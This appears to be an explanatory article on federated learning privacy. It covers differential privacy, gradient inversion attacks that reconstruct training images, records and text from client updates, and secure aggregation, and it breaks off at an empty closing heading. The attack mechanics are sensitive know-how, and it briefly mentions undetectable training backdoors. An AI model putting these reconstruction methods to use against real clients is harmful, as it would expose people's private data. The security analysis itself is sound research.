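# Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning: What Verification Can and Cannot Guarantee

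## How federated learning works and what can be verified about it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold. A coordinating server sends the current model to the parties, known as clients. Each client trains the model a little further on its own data and sends back the changes, which the server merges into the next version. In the original form of federated learning, the data never leaves the client.

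McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the term "federated learning" with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They pointed out that the text people type is ideal training data for a keyboard but is also private, since it includes passwords, web addresses and messages. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, list later uses in Google's Android keyboard, Apple's Siri, hospitals training on their medical records and banks building fraud detectors.

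Leaving the data on the phone does not settle whether it stays private, or the separate question of whether the resulting model can be trusted when some participants may be hostile.

### One round of training

A model here is a long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them so that a measure of error, the loss, goes down. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight, and a small step against the gradient reduces the loss. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

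1. The server selects some clients. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current weights and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and computes an update.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them, usually as an average. It may drop stragglers once enough clients have reported.
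5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model and begins again.

On phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Most of the protections apply at step 4, including encryption that hides individual updates and noise that blurs their total.

What the client sends depends on the algorithm. In the simpler one, FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), client $k$ computes the average gradient $g_k$ over its $n_k$ examples at the current weights $w_t$. If all $K$ clients take part and hold $n$ examples between them, the server then computes

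$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k ,$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A client with three times the data counts three times as much. The result is exactly the step the server would have taken had it held all the data itself.

The trouble is that phones compute quickly and upload slowly, so sending one gradient per round wastes the connection. FedAvg (federated averaging) has each client take many steps before it reports. The client splits its data into batches of size $B$, passes over the data $E$ times with a step after each batch, and returns the weights it ends up with, written $v_k$ for client $k$. The server averages them:

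$$w_{t+1} = \frac{n_1 v_1 + n_2 v_2 + \dots + n_K v_K}{n} .$$

In FedAvg, a client that makes 20 passes over 600 examples in batches of 50 takes 240 gradient steps between messages. If each client makes a single pass with its whole dataset as one batch, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD. McMahan and colleagues found that FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than synchronised gradient descent.

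Averaging the weights of separately trained networks does not always produce a good model. The paper that introduced FedAvg tested this with two digit-recognition networks trained on separate samples of 600 images. The averaged model was bad when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did better on the full dataset than either network alone. Every FedAvg round starts from shared weights, so this result suggests that averaging can work there, but it is experimental evidence and not a proof.

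The difference between the algorithms also matters to an eavesdropper. A FedSGD update is a gradient at weights the server has, whereas a FedAvg update combines many steps whose intermediate weights the server never receives.

### Phones, institutions and a changed definition

Avent and colleagues call the phone setting cross-device and contrast it with cross-silo learning, where the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them. A cross-device system may include as many as ten billion devices. The server cannot select a particular phone, each phone will probably take part only once in a task, and 5% or more of the phones in a round are likely to drop out. Hospitals can be selected individually, stay online and can take part in every round. A cryptographic protocol for phones therefore has to tolerate constant dropouts, while one for hospitals mostly doesn't. A single hostile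 client is a bigger problem among hospitals, since one of five equal partners supplies a fifth of every average, while one phone among millions may hardly matter.

The 2019 definition of federated learning covered both settings and required that raw data be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) dropped that requirement. Under its definition, clients should keep full control over their data, which computations may use it and how far those computations anonymise the results, regardless of where the computing happens. The change had three practical reasons. Phones could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, outsiders had little means of checking what the server did, and coordinating training across phones that differ in hardware, software and availability caused constant operational trouble.

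The keyboard system that Google described in 2026 counts as federated learning under the new wording, but not under the 2019 wording. Phones upload encrypted training data, and the training takes place on servers, inside hardware-isolated areas of the processor meant to shut out even the machines' operator. A sceptic could say, with some justification, that Google changed the definition to fit its next product. But the 2024 paper also concedes that the label alone never gave a full picture of a system's privacy. That seems right, and it is a good reason to examine what a given system guarantees.

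### Who might attack, and what they might gain

McMahan and colleagues correctly argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less, but it can still reveal a lot. For example, they note in a footnote that in a simple text model with a separate weight for each vocabulary word, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

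Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, write that updates do not reflect private or personal information about users. The footnote refutes that as a general claim, which also seems inconsistent with the survey's own listing of gradient leakage as a threat. Avent and colleagues more carefully say that the basic method can reduce exposure considerably but carries no formal guarantee of privacy.

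How much leaks, and to whom, depends on the attacker:

- An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and tries to learn all it can from what it receives. This describes an attacker who can read and store the incoming data but cannot put new code on the server.
- A malicious server may break the protocol. It can send different models to different clients and compare the responses, a trick that the protocol in *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) aims to detect. It can also invent clients, so that a total supposedly covering hundreds of people contains only one real contribution.
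- A Byzantine client may send anything at all, alone or in collusion with others. (The term comes from distributed computing, where it describes a component that fails in arbitrary ways.) Clients can be inquisitive as well as destructive: *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Cross-Silo Federated Learning with Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) assumes organisations that want to learn about their competitors' data.
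- An outsider may simply hold the finished model. A keyboard model can end up on hundreds of millions of phones. Partial control of one phone is enough to put queries to the model, and full control exposes the weights.

The most direct attack on privacy is gradient inversion, which reconstructs training examples from an update. A subtler one is membership inference, which works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. That alone can be damaging if, say, all the records came from a cancer clinic. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2024) counts both among the attacks that researchers have demonstrated against plain federated learning.

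Other attackers try to change the model's behaviour. They can poison the model during training with manipulated data or updates, or alter only the inputs it receives after training.

### Two meanings of robustness

Researchers use the word "robust" for resistance to either kind of interference. A training procedure is robust to sabotage if it still yields a good model even when some fraction of the clients send corrupted contributions. A finished model is robust to altered inputs if no small change to an input, such as a slight shift in some pixels of a photograph, changes its answer.

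Freedom from poisoning and robustness to small input changes are separate properties. A model trained only by honest clients can still be fragile. Avent and colleagues note that small, deliberately chosen perturbations can often reduce an ordinarily trained image classifier's accuracy to zero on standard benchmarks. A poisoned model can also be stable under small input changes. If poisoning has trained it to label green cars as birds, it may keep doing so when the pixels change slightly.

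A backdoor attack combines the two problems: the attacker corrupts the training so that the model gives the wrong answer when a later input contains a chosen mark. Federated learning makes both problems harder to handle because it lets many strangers contribute to the training and sends them the weights, which an attacker needs to compute an effective perturbation directly. Privacy measures can also make poisoning harder to detect, because they can prevent the server from inspecting individual updates.

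### Differential privacy

To prove that a system protects privacy, one first needs a definition exact enough to prove. The usual choice is differential privacy. It applies to a randomised procedure $\mathcal{A}$ and compares what the procedure would produce from two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ only in one participant's contribution. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

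$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S) + \delta .$$

So taking part or staying out changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus $\delta$. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean more privacy.

Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, illustrates the definition. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they have ever evaded tax. In the version that OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys* describes, each respondent secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they tell the truth. If it lands tails, they flip again, then tell the truth on heads or lie on tails. They therefore tell the truth with probability 3/4 and lie with probability 1/4.

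A "yes" is thus three times as likely from an evader as from a non-evader, and the reverse is true of a "no". The largest ratio is 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$, with $\delta = 0$. If someone initially thought a respondent had a 20% chance of being an evader, a "yes" would raise that to about 43%, so the respondent could still credibly deny it.

The researcher can still estimate the share of evaders. If a fraction $p$ of people are evaders, the expected share of "yes" answers is $1/4 + p/2$. With 350 "yes" answers from 1,000 people, the estimate is $p = 2 \times (0.35 - 0.25) = 20\%$. This estimate is less precise, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if the same number of people answered a direct question honestly.

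The factor allowed by the definition grows exponentially with $\varepsilon$, from 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$ to about 22,000 at $\varepsilon = 10$. The slack $\delta$ has to be tiny, because a procedure that publishes the entire dataset with probability $\delta$, and otherwise prints nothing, satisfies the definition. In federated learning, "one participant's contribution" usually means all the records of one client, and protecting all of them is a much stronger guarantee than protecting a single typed sentence.

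Who adds the randomness also matters. The survey respondents flipped their own coins, so they did not have to trust the researcher. In training, a server can add noise once to the combined update, which reduces accuracy far less than having each participant add noise, but the guarantee then depends on the server actually doing so. Each round of training can also leak a little information, so someone has to keep a running total of the privacy loss, which is called privacy accounting.

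None of this makes identification impossible. A finite $\varepsilon$ limits how much an attacker can learn from someone's participation, and the strength of the protection depends on how tight that limit is. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a promise that identification is impossible as an example of what a vendor might offer, and in 2025 it published guidelines to help buyers evaluate such claims.

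### What formal verification needs

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the steps, that a system has a stated property. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) treat soundness as the basic requirement, meaning that whatever a tool establishes must be true of the program's actual executions. They add that tools are often sound only under certain assumptions, such as that numbers are exact when a real computer rounds them, and that these assumptions must be stated openly.

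A proof therefore needs a definite system, a precise property and a list of assumptions. "The server is private" is too vague to prove. Avent and colleagues sketch a usable claim, in which the system guarantees differential privacy at level $\varepsilon$ against an attacker who can observe everything on the server but not influence it, controls at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the clients, and cannot break the encryption. Against a stronger attacker, the guarantee may weaken to some larger $\varepsilon_0$ or disappear.

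"System" is the most ambiguous of these words, because someone who reports having verified federated learning may have checked an algorithm, the code that implements it, a particular training run or the trained network.

A proof about an algorithm covers every possible dataset, but it does not show that programmers implemented the algorithm correctly, so a proof about the code is also useful. Even that proof may not apply to the compiled program that the processor runs. Urban and Miné explain that the aviation software standard DO-178C accepts source-level verification for the compiled program only if the compilation is certified too. Participants also need to know which program a remote server is running. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, can identify the program, but someone must still read the code to find out whether it protects them.

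Verifying a training run means checking whether the clients in each round computed their updates by the declared rule, and whether the server added up the updates it accepted. *SoK*, a 2026 survey by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, examined 13 systems that produce this kind of evidence. Ten address correct aggregation, but only six address correct local training, which takes far more computation to prove. Such evidence does not rule out poisoning, because a client can follow every rule while training on data it poisoned beforehand.

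Most formal work on machine learning has concentrated on the finished network, which is a fixed mathematical function. One can try to prove that no small change to a given input alters the network's output. But inspecting the finished network does not replace checking how it was trained. Rizzini and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an untrusted trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

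Differential privacy cannot be verified at this last stage for a more basic reason. The formula compares the probabilities of outputs across two possible datasets, but a finished network is a single output, so nobody can determine $\varepsilon$ from its weights.

Any claim that a system is "verified" needs to specify what was checked, what was assumed, and what was left out. For example, the privacy guarantees for Google's keyboard models in 2024 mathematically bounded the effect of any one device on the trained model. As Daly and colleagues acknowledged that year, this bound depended on the server honestly adding noise, which no phone owner could check.

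## Reconstructing training data from one model update

When a client sends a gradient without added noise, the server can sometimes calculate the exact training examples that produced it. This is called gradient inversion, and its simplest form requires a single division.

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the idea in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), with a method closer to guessing. The attacker starts with random pixels and a random label (the category the model should learn to assign), computes the gradient they would produce, and compares it with the client's gradient $g$. The attacker then keeps adjusting the guess $(x, y)$ to shrink the difference:

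$$\min_{x,\,y}\; \lVert \nabla_w\, \ell(x, y) - g \rVert^2 .$$

Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, say this method can accurately recover up to eight images at once, though mostly for small images and simple networks. The search can also end at a wrong image, and the attacker may be unable to tell.

Analytic attacks solve for the input directly instead of searching for it. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recover whole batches this way from one FedSGD gradient and can check each recovered example without seeing the original.

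### Why one neuron can reveal one example

The attack targets the network's first layer, which must be fully connected (each neuron receives every number in the input $x$). Neuron $j$ has weights $w_j$ and a bias $b_j$. It computes $z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$ and outputs $\max(0, z_j)$, a function called ReLU. If $z_j$ is negative, the neuron outputs zero and contributes nothing to the gradient.

Let $c_j = \partial \ell / \partial z_j$ be the sensitivity, the rate at which the loss changes with $z_j$. Raising the bias slightly raises $z_j$ by the same amount. Raising a weight slightly raises $z_j$ by that amount times the matching input. The chain rule therefore gives

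$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = c_j\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = c_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{\partial \ell / \partial w_j}{\partial \ell / \partial b_j}.$$

The server receives both gradients. It does not need to know the sensitivity, because that cancels.

In a batch, the contributions add up. If $A_j$ is the set of examples that activate neuron $j$, the server sees

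$$G_j = \sum_{i \in A_j} c_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad h_j = \sum_{i \in A_j} c_{ij} .$$

When $A_j$ contains exactly one example, the ratio $G_j / h_j$ is still that example, however many others are in the batch.

Suppose a client trains on two examples, $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$. Neuron A has weights $(1, -1)$ and a bias of 0, so $z$ is 1 for the first example and $-3$ for the second, and the neuron fires only for the first. If the sensitivity is 0.5, the weight gradient is $0.5 \times (2, 1) = (1, 0.5)$ and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $(2, 1)$, the first example.

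### The cascade

Neuron B fires for both examples, with sensitivities 0.2 and 0.4. Its weight gradient is $0.2 \times (2,1) + 0.4 \times (0,3) = (0.4, 1.4)$ and its bias gradient is 0.6. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives about $(0.67, 2.33)$, which matches neither example.

But the server has already recovered the first example from neuron A. It runs that example through its own copy of the model and finds that the example's sensitivity at neuron B is 0.2. It then subtracts $0.2 \times (2,1) = (0.4, 0.2)$ from the weight gradient and 0.2 from the bias gradient, which leaves $(0, 1.2)$ and 0.4. The ratio is now $(0, 3)$, which is the second example.

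On a real batch, the server recovers every example that some neuron isolates, subtracts their contributions, and looks for neurons that now have only one unknown example. It repeats this until no such neuron remains. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi took the procedure from Luby Transform codes, which repair data lost in transmission. Each check in these codes combines several pieces of a message, and the receiver starts with the checks that have only one piece missing.

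The subtraction avoids a limit on earlier attacks. Each neuron has a flat boundary through the space of possible inputs and fires for everything on one side. If three examples form a triangle and a fourth lies inside it, a straight line can separate any corner from the other examples, but not the inner point. Diana, Nusser, Xu and Neglia proved in 2025 that an attack relying only on isolated examples can recover no more of them than there are corners on the batch's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it. The bound is tightest for data with few columns, which made tables look comparatively safe. But once the server removes one corner of the triangle, the inner point becomes a corner of the remaining shape and can be isolated too.

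Even a ratio that mixes several examples reveals something about them. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, show that it is always a combination of the inputs with coefficients that add up to one (here, one third of the first example and two thirds of the second). They use this constraint to narrow the older guess-and-adjust search, so an attacker can use the gradient even when no neuron isolates a single example.

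### How the attacker knows a recovery is genuine

The server needs to reject false candidates, because subtracting one would corrupt every later step. It also needs the example's label, because the sensitivities depend on it. A single test determines both whether a candidate is real and what its label is.

For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, an example that alone activates neuron $j$ must satisfy

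$$h_j = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{k} \left(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]\right) \frac{\partial u_k}{\partial z_j},$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $u_k$ is the network's score for class $k$, $p_k$ is the probability it assigns to that class, and the bracket is 1 for the true label $y$ and 0 otherwise. The server can compute everything on the right except $y$, so it tries every label. A genuine example matches the observed bias gradient under its true label. A mixture such as $(0.67, 2.33)$ should match under none, because no single example in the batch has those values.

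Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi prove that two labels give the same value with probability zero if the weights come from a continuous distribution. They offer a convincing argument for mixtures, but no theorem. The recovered labels were correct on all eight datasets they tested.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) gives a different certificate, for a malicious server that can contact the same client repeatedly. The server gives all first-layer neurons the same weights but different biases, so their boundaries cut the input space into parallel slices. It then rescales and subtracts the gradients of neighbouring neurons to obtain a weighted sum of the examples in each slice.

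In the next round, the server cuts each occupied slice more finely and changes the network's output weights, which changes how much each example contributes to the sums. It then tests whether the old sum is a linear combination of the new ones. It will be if every new slice holds at most one example, but not if two examples share a slice, because their contributions will have changed in different proportions. Diana and colleagues prove that this test is correct with probability 1, provided the examples in the slice are linearly independent and a technical condition on the loss holds.

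In the main experiment, the attack recovered all 2,048 Californian census records on a client in 11 rounds and certified them in the 12th. The earlier attack used for comparison needed 20 rounds. After four rounds, the earlier attack had nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell which were which. A false row of census figures looks like any other row, unlike a badly reconstructed photograph, which a person can often recognise. Rounding errors limit the newer attack in practice and prevented full recovery on a set of motion-sensor readings.

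The census attack requires a client that returns with the same data for a dozen rounds, so a hospital is a more suitable target than a phone. The cascade needs only one gradient, and its passive version works without any tampering by the server.

### How much the cascade recovers

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested a two-layer network with 1,000 first-layer neurons. With an honest-but-curious server, the average share of the batch recovered was:

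| Dataset | 64 examples | 128 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| HARUS (motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
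| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The passive attack achieves 94 to 100% recovery on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 at batch sizes up to 128. The paper's summary gives this range for image benchmarks generally, but it does not hold for the other image sets, and on handwritten digits the attack barely works at 128. Still, the best earlier passive attack, SPEAR++, handled batches of at most about 65 at the same network width.

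Recovery depends on whether the cascade starts and continues. In one batch of 256, five passes recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples, and the process then stalled with 61 recovered in total. Atypical images, many of them unusually dark, were recovered first because they activate neurons that almost no other images activate. If the same holds for medical records, the patients with the most unusual values would be the most exposed.

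A malicious server can do better by choosing the biases. Raising a neuron's bias makes it fire for more examples, and lowering it makes it fire for fewer. The cascade needs some neurons that fire for just one example so that it can start, and others that fire for several so that it can continue. Luby's codes specify a distribution that balances the two, and the server can set the biases to imitate it. With no sample data, this method recovered 98% of ImageNet batches of 300. With one batch of similar data to calibrate the biases, the server recovered more than 90% at batch sizes of several hundred on many of the datasets, including every record in HARUS batches of 512.

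Luby's guarantee assumes random links between checks and message pieces, but here the data determines which neurons fire. So there is no theorem about how much of a batch the cascade will recover, although each example it does recover can be checked.

### Conditions the attack needs

This reconstruction requires the first layer to be fully connected with ReLU. That is common in models for tabular data, but most image classifiers start with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the picture. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave those to future work. Eltaras and colleagues partly address them by applying the division at the first fully connected layer and then working backwards through the convolutions to the image. They demonstrate this for single examples and extend it to small batches.

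Reconstruction also requires that the client send the gradient of a single FedSGD step and that the server see that gradient on its own, without noise. If the server saw only the sum of many clients' gradients, it would have to reconstruct a much larger batch, and noise would disrupt both the division and the certificate.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi describe the passive target as an "honestly trained network", but they ran the passive tests on randomly initialised weights. Those weights are realistic for the first round of training from scratch, but the tests provide little evidence about much later rounds. *CENSOR* (2025), which tested five older attacks on images, found that the threat lay mostly in the first few passes over the data. The cascade experiments also used 64-bit arithmetic. Most training uses 32 bits or fewer, and at that precision rounding errors could plausibly build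 up over a long chain of subtractions.

### Several local steps

FedAvg removes the single-step condition, and most real systems use it or something like it. If a client turns the weights $w_0$ into $w_T$ over $T$ steps, the server sees the total change but not the weights in between:

$$w_0 - w_T = \eta \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \nabla \ell(w_\tau).$$

The division can still work despite this. If the same example is the only one to activate a neuron at every step, the changes in that neuron's weights and bias are still in the ratio $x$, at least with plain gradient steps. But the server can no longer compute exactly what to subtract, because the sensitivities depend on the hidden weights. Also, a neuron that responds to only one example at the start may respond to others later.

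Diana and colleagues tried their slicing attack on a client with 1,024 records. After 30 rounds with one local pass per round, in batches of 512, it recovered about 804 records correctly and reported 182 false ones. With five passes per round, in batches of 128, it recovered about 259 correctly and reported 27 false ones. The certificate now accepts some false records, but recovering a quarter of a client's records is still a serious leak. They used a very small learning rate, which helps the attacker by keeping the hidden weights close to their starting values.

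For images, attackers have gone back to searching. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) reconstructed images from updates that covered several local passes, and *NL-SME* (2025) avoided replaying the local training at each search step. In *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026) explain that NL-SME estimates a curved path between the two known sets of weights but matches the gradient at only one point on it. Their attack averages the gradient at seven points along such a path and adjusts dummy images until this average points in the same direction as the real update.

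After 100 local steps on CIFAR-100, the reconstructions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 26.5 decibels, equivalent to a typical pixel error of about 5% of the brightness range. After 250 steps, the error was about 7%, compared with about 24% for an attack designed for single steps. These results are good evidence that extra local steps are not a reliable defence, but they are weak evidence about large models because the networks were small and the images only 32 pixels across.

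### Text and transformers

Text seems harder to recover than images, because an attacker cannot adjust a word gradually toward a better match. According to *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), the first attack aimed at large language models, TAG (2021), adapted the image method. Newer attacks exploit the algebra of the transformer, the design behind most language models.

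A transformer turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers, its embedding. The query matrix, one of the weight matrices in the first attention layer, multiplies these embeddings. Its gradient has the form $Z^{\top} D$, where the rows of $Z$ are the embeddings as they enter that layer and $D$ holds the sensitivities. Every column of the gradient is therefore a combination of the embeddings that the client used. DAGER, an attack from 2024, tests each token in the vocabulary to see whether its embedding lies in the space that these columns span. This works while the batch contains fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers. Beyond that, the columns can span the whole space, and then every token passes the test.

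*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) extends recovery to larger batches. The attack assembles likely tokens into candidate sentences, computes the gradient of each, and picks the few sentences whose gradients best add up to the observed one. In tests on three models with up to about 8 billion weights, it recovered meaningful text even from batches of 128. In one batch of film reviews, DAGER garbled a sentence about a sequel that was "lack of choreography", while SOMP reproduced it word for word, including the grammatical error.

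Sending smaller updates does not necessarily protect the training data either. Many organisations adapt language models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. *MineGrad* (2026) reconstructed text almost perfectly from the gradients of those matrices alone, on several text-classification datasets.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs text from gradients with mild noise added. DAGER accepts or rejects each token, and a little noise makes it reject the correct ones. TIGER instead adjusts continuous embeddings to bring them as close as possible to the space that the gradient reveals. At noise levels where DAGER recovered almost nothing, TIGER still scored above 70% on a measure of word overlap. Stronger noise can stop TIGER, but the result shows that mild noise may not protect training data.

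### Are the attacks realistic?

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) argue that the danger to modern image models is overstated. They made the attack easier for an honest-but-curious server by using a single image and one training step, and by giving it the correct label. Of five modern classifiers trained on full-size ImageNet pictures, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable image, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that reconstruction to noise. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when trained normally.

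Small design choices could determine whether the attack worked. Two versions of an older network, ResNet-18, had the same depth, width and capacity and differed only in whether a normalisation step came before or after each convolution. The attack succeeded on only one. Valadi and colleagues suggest that normalising with statistics from the current input hides that input, and that design features that engineers chose for accuracy happen to reduce leakage.

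In a Swedish pilot, two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the model weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project ended without an extension. If the attack was infeasible in that setting, patients lost a useful tool with no gain in privacy.

But the pilot used tabular data, and Valadi and colleagues tested only images. They acknowledge this, and also that they tried one target image per setting and excluded malicious servers and attackers who use pretrained models of what images look like. They warn that common medical-imaging set-ups, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

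Researchers who work on text draw the opposite conclusion. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) argues that the field has underestimated the threat to language models because it had barely tested attacks under practical training conditions. Kalikman and colleagues likewise warn that the risk may be greater than the failure of existing attacks suggests.

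Most of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different systems in mind. Valadi and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a passive server can rebuild photographs from a modern vision model by matching gradients. Their results don't show that patient records are safe when a hospital trains a small fully connected network on them, or that emails are safe when a company fine-tunes a language model on them.

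The main disagreement is over what a failed attack shows. Valadi and colleagues take their failures as evidence that the gradients do not contain the image in a form that matching can extract. For several models, they also found that steps towards the true image improved the match no more than random steps did. But for two of the resistant models, in versions adapted to small images, steps towards the true image did look better than random ones, and the attack still failed.

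In one experiment, an attack on the object detector YOLOv8-nano in an unusual training mode produced a uniform blank when run in 32-bit arithmetic. The same attack in 64-bit arithmetic revealed faint but visible structure. A tester who had stopped at 32 bits would have missed this and declared the model safe.

The cascade's collapse at 256 examples is just as ambiguous. For each number in an input, the first-layer weight gradient has 1,000 entries, one per neuron, while the batch has only 256 unknown values. Having more entries than unknowns does not prove that the batch is recoverable, but it gives no reason to think the information is lost. The cascade collapsed because it ran out of isolated examples, which this particular method needs.

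The same caution applies to defences. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, tested a new noise-based defence against five known attacks, none of which was an analytic attack like the cascade. Their theoretical guarantee rests on assumptions about the gradients and covers only the distance between the true input and inputs that exactly reproduce the noisy gradient. An attacker can consider other inputs, for instance by using knowledge of what typical inputs look like.

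A successful attack proves that data can leak under the tested conditions. When skilled and persistent testers fail to reconstruct the data, their failure can be useful evidence of privacy, but it doesn't rule out leaks through attacks that nobody tried. Users want a guarantee that covers every method, including those not yet published.

### What "the data never leaves the device" establishes

The phrase is true and useful as a claim about storage and transmission. If the client trains locally, the server does not build up a database of raw records that a thief could copy or an employee could browse. Records that the client never trains on do not enter the update. To get the records it did train on, an attacker has to obtain the update and reconstruct them mathematically, and the known methods for doing this fail on some models.

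Keeping training data on the client does not establish that the server cannot learn it. In the small example above, neither $(2,1)$ nor $(0,3)$ left the client, yet the server recovered both. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update contains no more information than its training data, but that limit still allows an update to reveal all of the data.

Whether an update reveals the training examples it was computed from depends on the architecture, the batch size, the number of local steps and even the order of operations inside a layer. A proof of privacy therefore has to limit what the server receives, or what anyone could infer from it by any method.

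## Secure aggregation: a proof that the server sees only the sum

The server needs only the sum of the clients' updates to take a training step. Secure aggregation is a type of protocol that reveals only this sum to the server. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known version, designed at Google for phones, which often drop out and cannot contact each other directly. The paper proves that the server learns nothing about the clients' updates beyond their sum.

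### Masks that cancel

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that 104 becomes 4. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. The first client of the pair adds it and the second subtracts it. If A and B agree on 30, A and C on 62, and B and C on 48, then:

- A sends 5 + 30 + 62 = 97.
- B sends 7 − 30 + 48 = 25.
- C sends 9 − 62 − 48 = −101, which wraps around to 99.

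The server adds 97, 25 and 99 to get 221, which wraps around to 21. That is the correct total, because each mask was added once and subtracted once.

The server learns nothing else from the three messages. Inputs of 20, 1 and 0 with masks of 0, 77 and 24 would have produced the same messages. Every set of inputs that totals 21 can produce them with exactly 100 choices of masks, so the messages give no evidence for one set over another, however much computing power the server has.

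A real update may contain a million numbers, which the client rounds to integers, and each number needs its own mask. To avoid sending such long masks, each pair of clients uses Diffie-Hellman key exchange to agree on a short secret seed, which both expand into the same long list of random-looking numbers. Each client keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key through the server. Either client can compute the seed from its own private key and the other's public key, but the server, which sees both public keys, cannot feasibly compute it. This makes the protocol practical, but its secrecy now depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve.

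### Clients that drop out

Suppose C's phone loses its connection before sending its message. The server adds the messages from A and B and gets 97 + 25 = 122, which wraps around to 22, but their inputs total 12. The extra 10 comes from the masks they shared with C. The server could ask A and B for those masks, but either phone might disconnect before answering, and then the server would have to start another repair.

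Bonawitz and colleagues solved this with secret sharing. Early in the protocol, each client splits its private key into shares, encrypts them, and sends one to each of the other clients. Any $t$ shares are enough to recover the key, while $t-1$ reveal nothing about it. If $t = 2$, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is a point on the line. Two points determine the line, but a single point is compatible with any height. When C disappears, the server collects $t$ shares of C's key from the survivors and recomputes C's masks.

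But C may only have been slow. If its 99 arrives after the server has recomputed the masks, the server can calculate 99 + 62 + 48 = 209, which wraps around to C's input, 9. A dishonest server could get the same result by falsely claiming that C had dropped out.

Each client therefore adds a second mask, which it generates alone, and distributes shares of that mask's seed as well:

| Client | Input | With pairwise masks | Private mask | Message sent |
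|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 97 | 40 | 37 |
| B | 7 | 25 | 71 | 96 |
| C | 9 | 99 | 17 | 16 |

The messages total 49 after wrapping around, and the private masks total 28, which leaves 21.

In the last step, unmasking, the server must declare each client either present or dropped. For a client declared present, the other clients send the server shares of its private mask. For one declared dropped, they send shares of its key. An honest client never sends both kinds of share for the same client. If the server declares C dropped and C's masked value of 16 then arrives late, the server can remove the pairwise masks to get 26, but this still includes C's private mask, so C's input stays hidden.

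### The theorem and its assumptions

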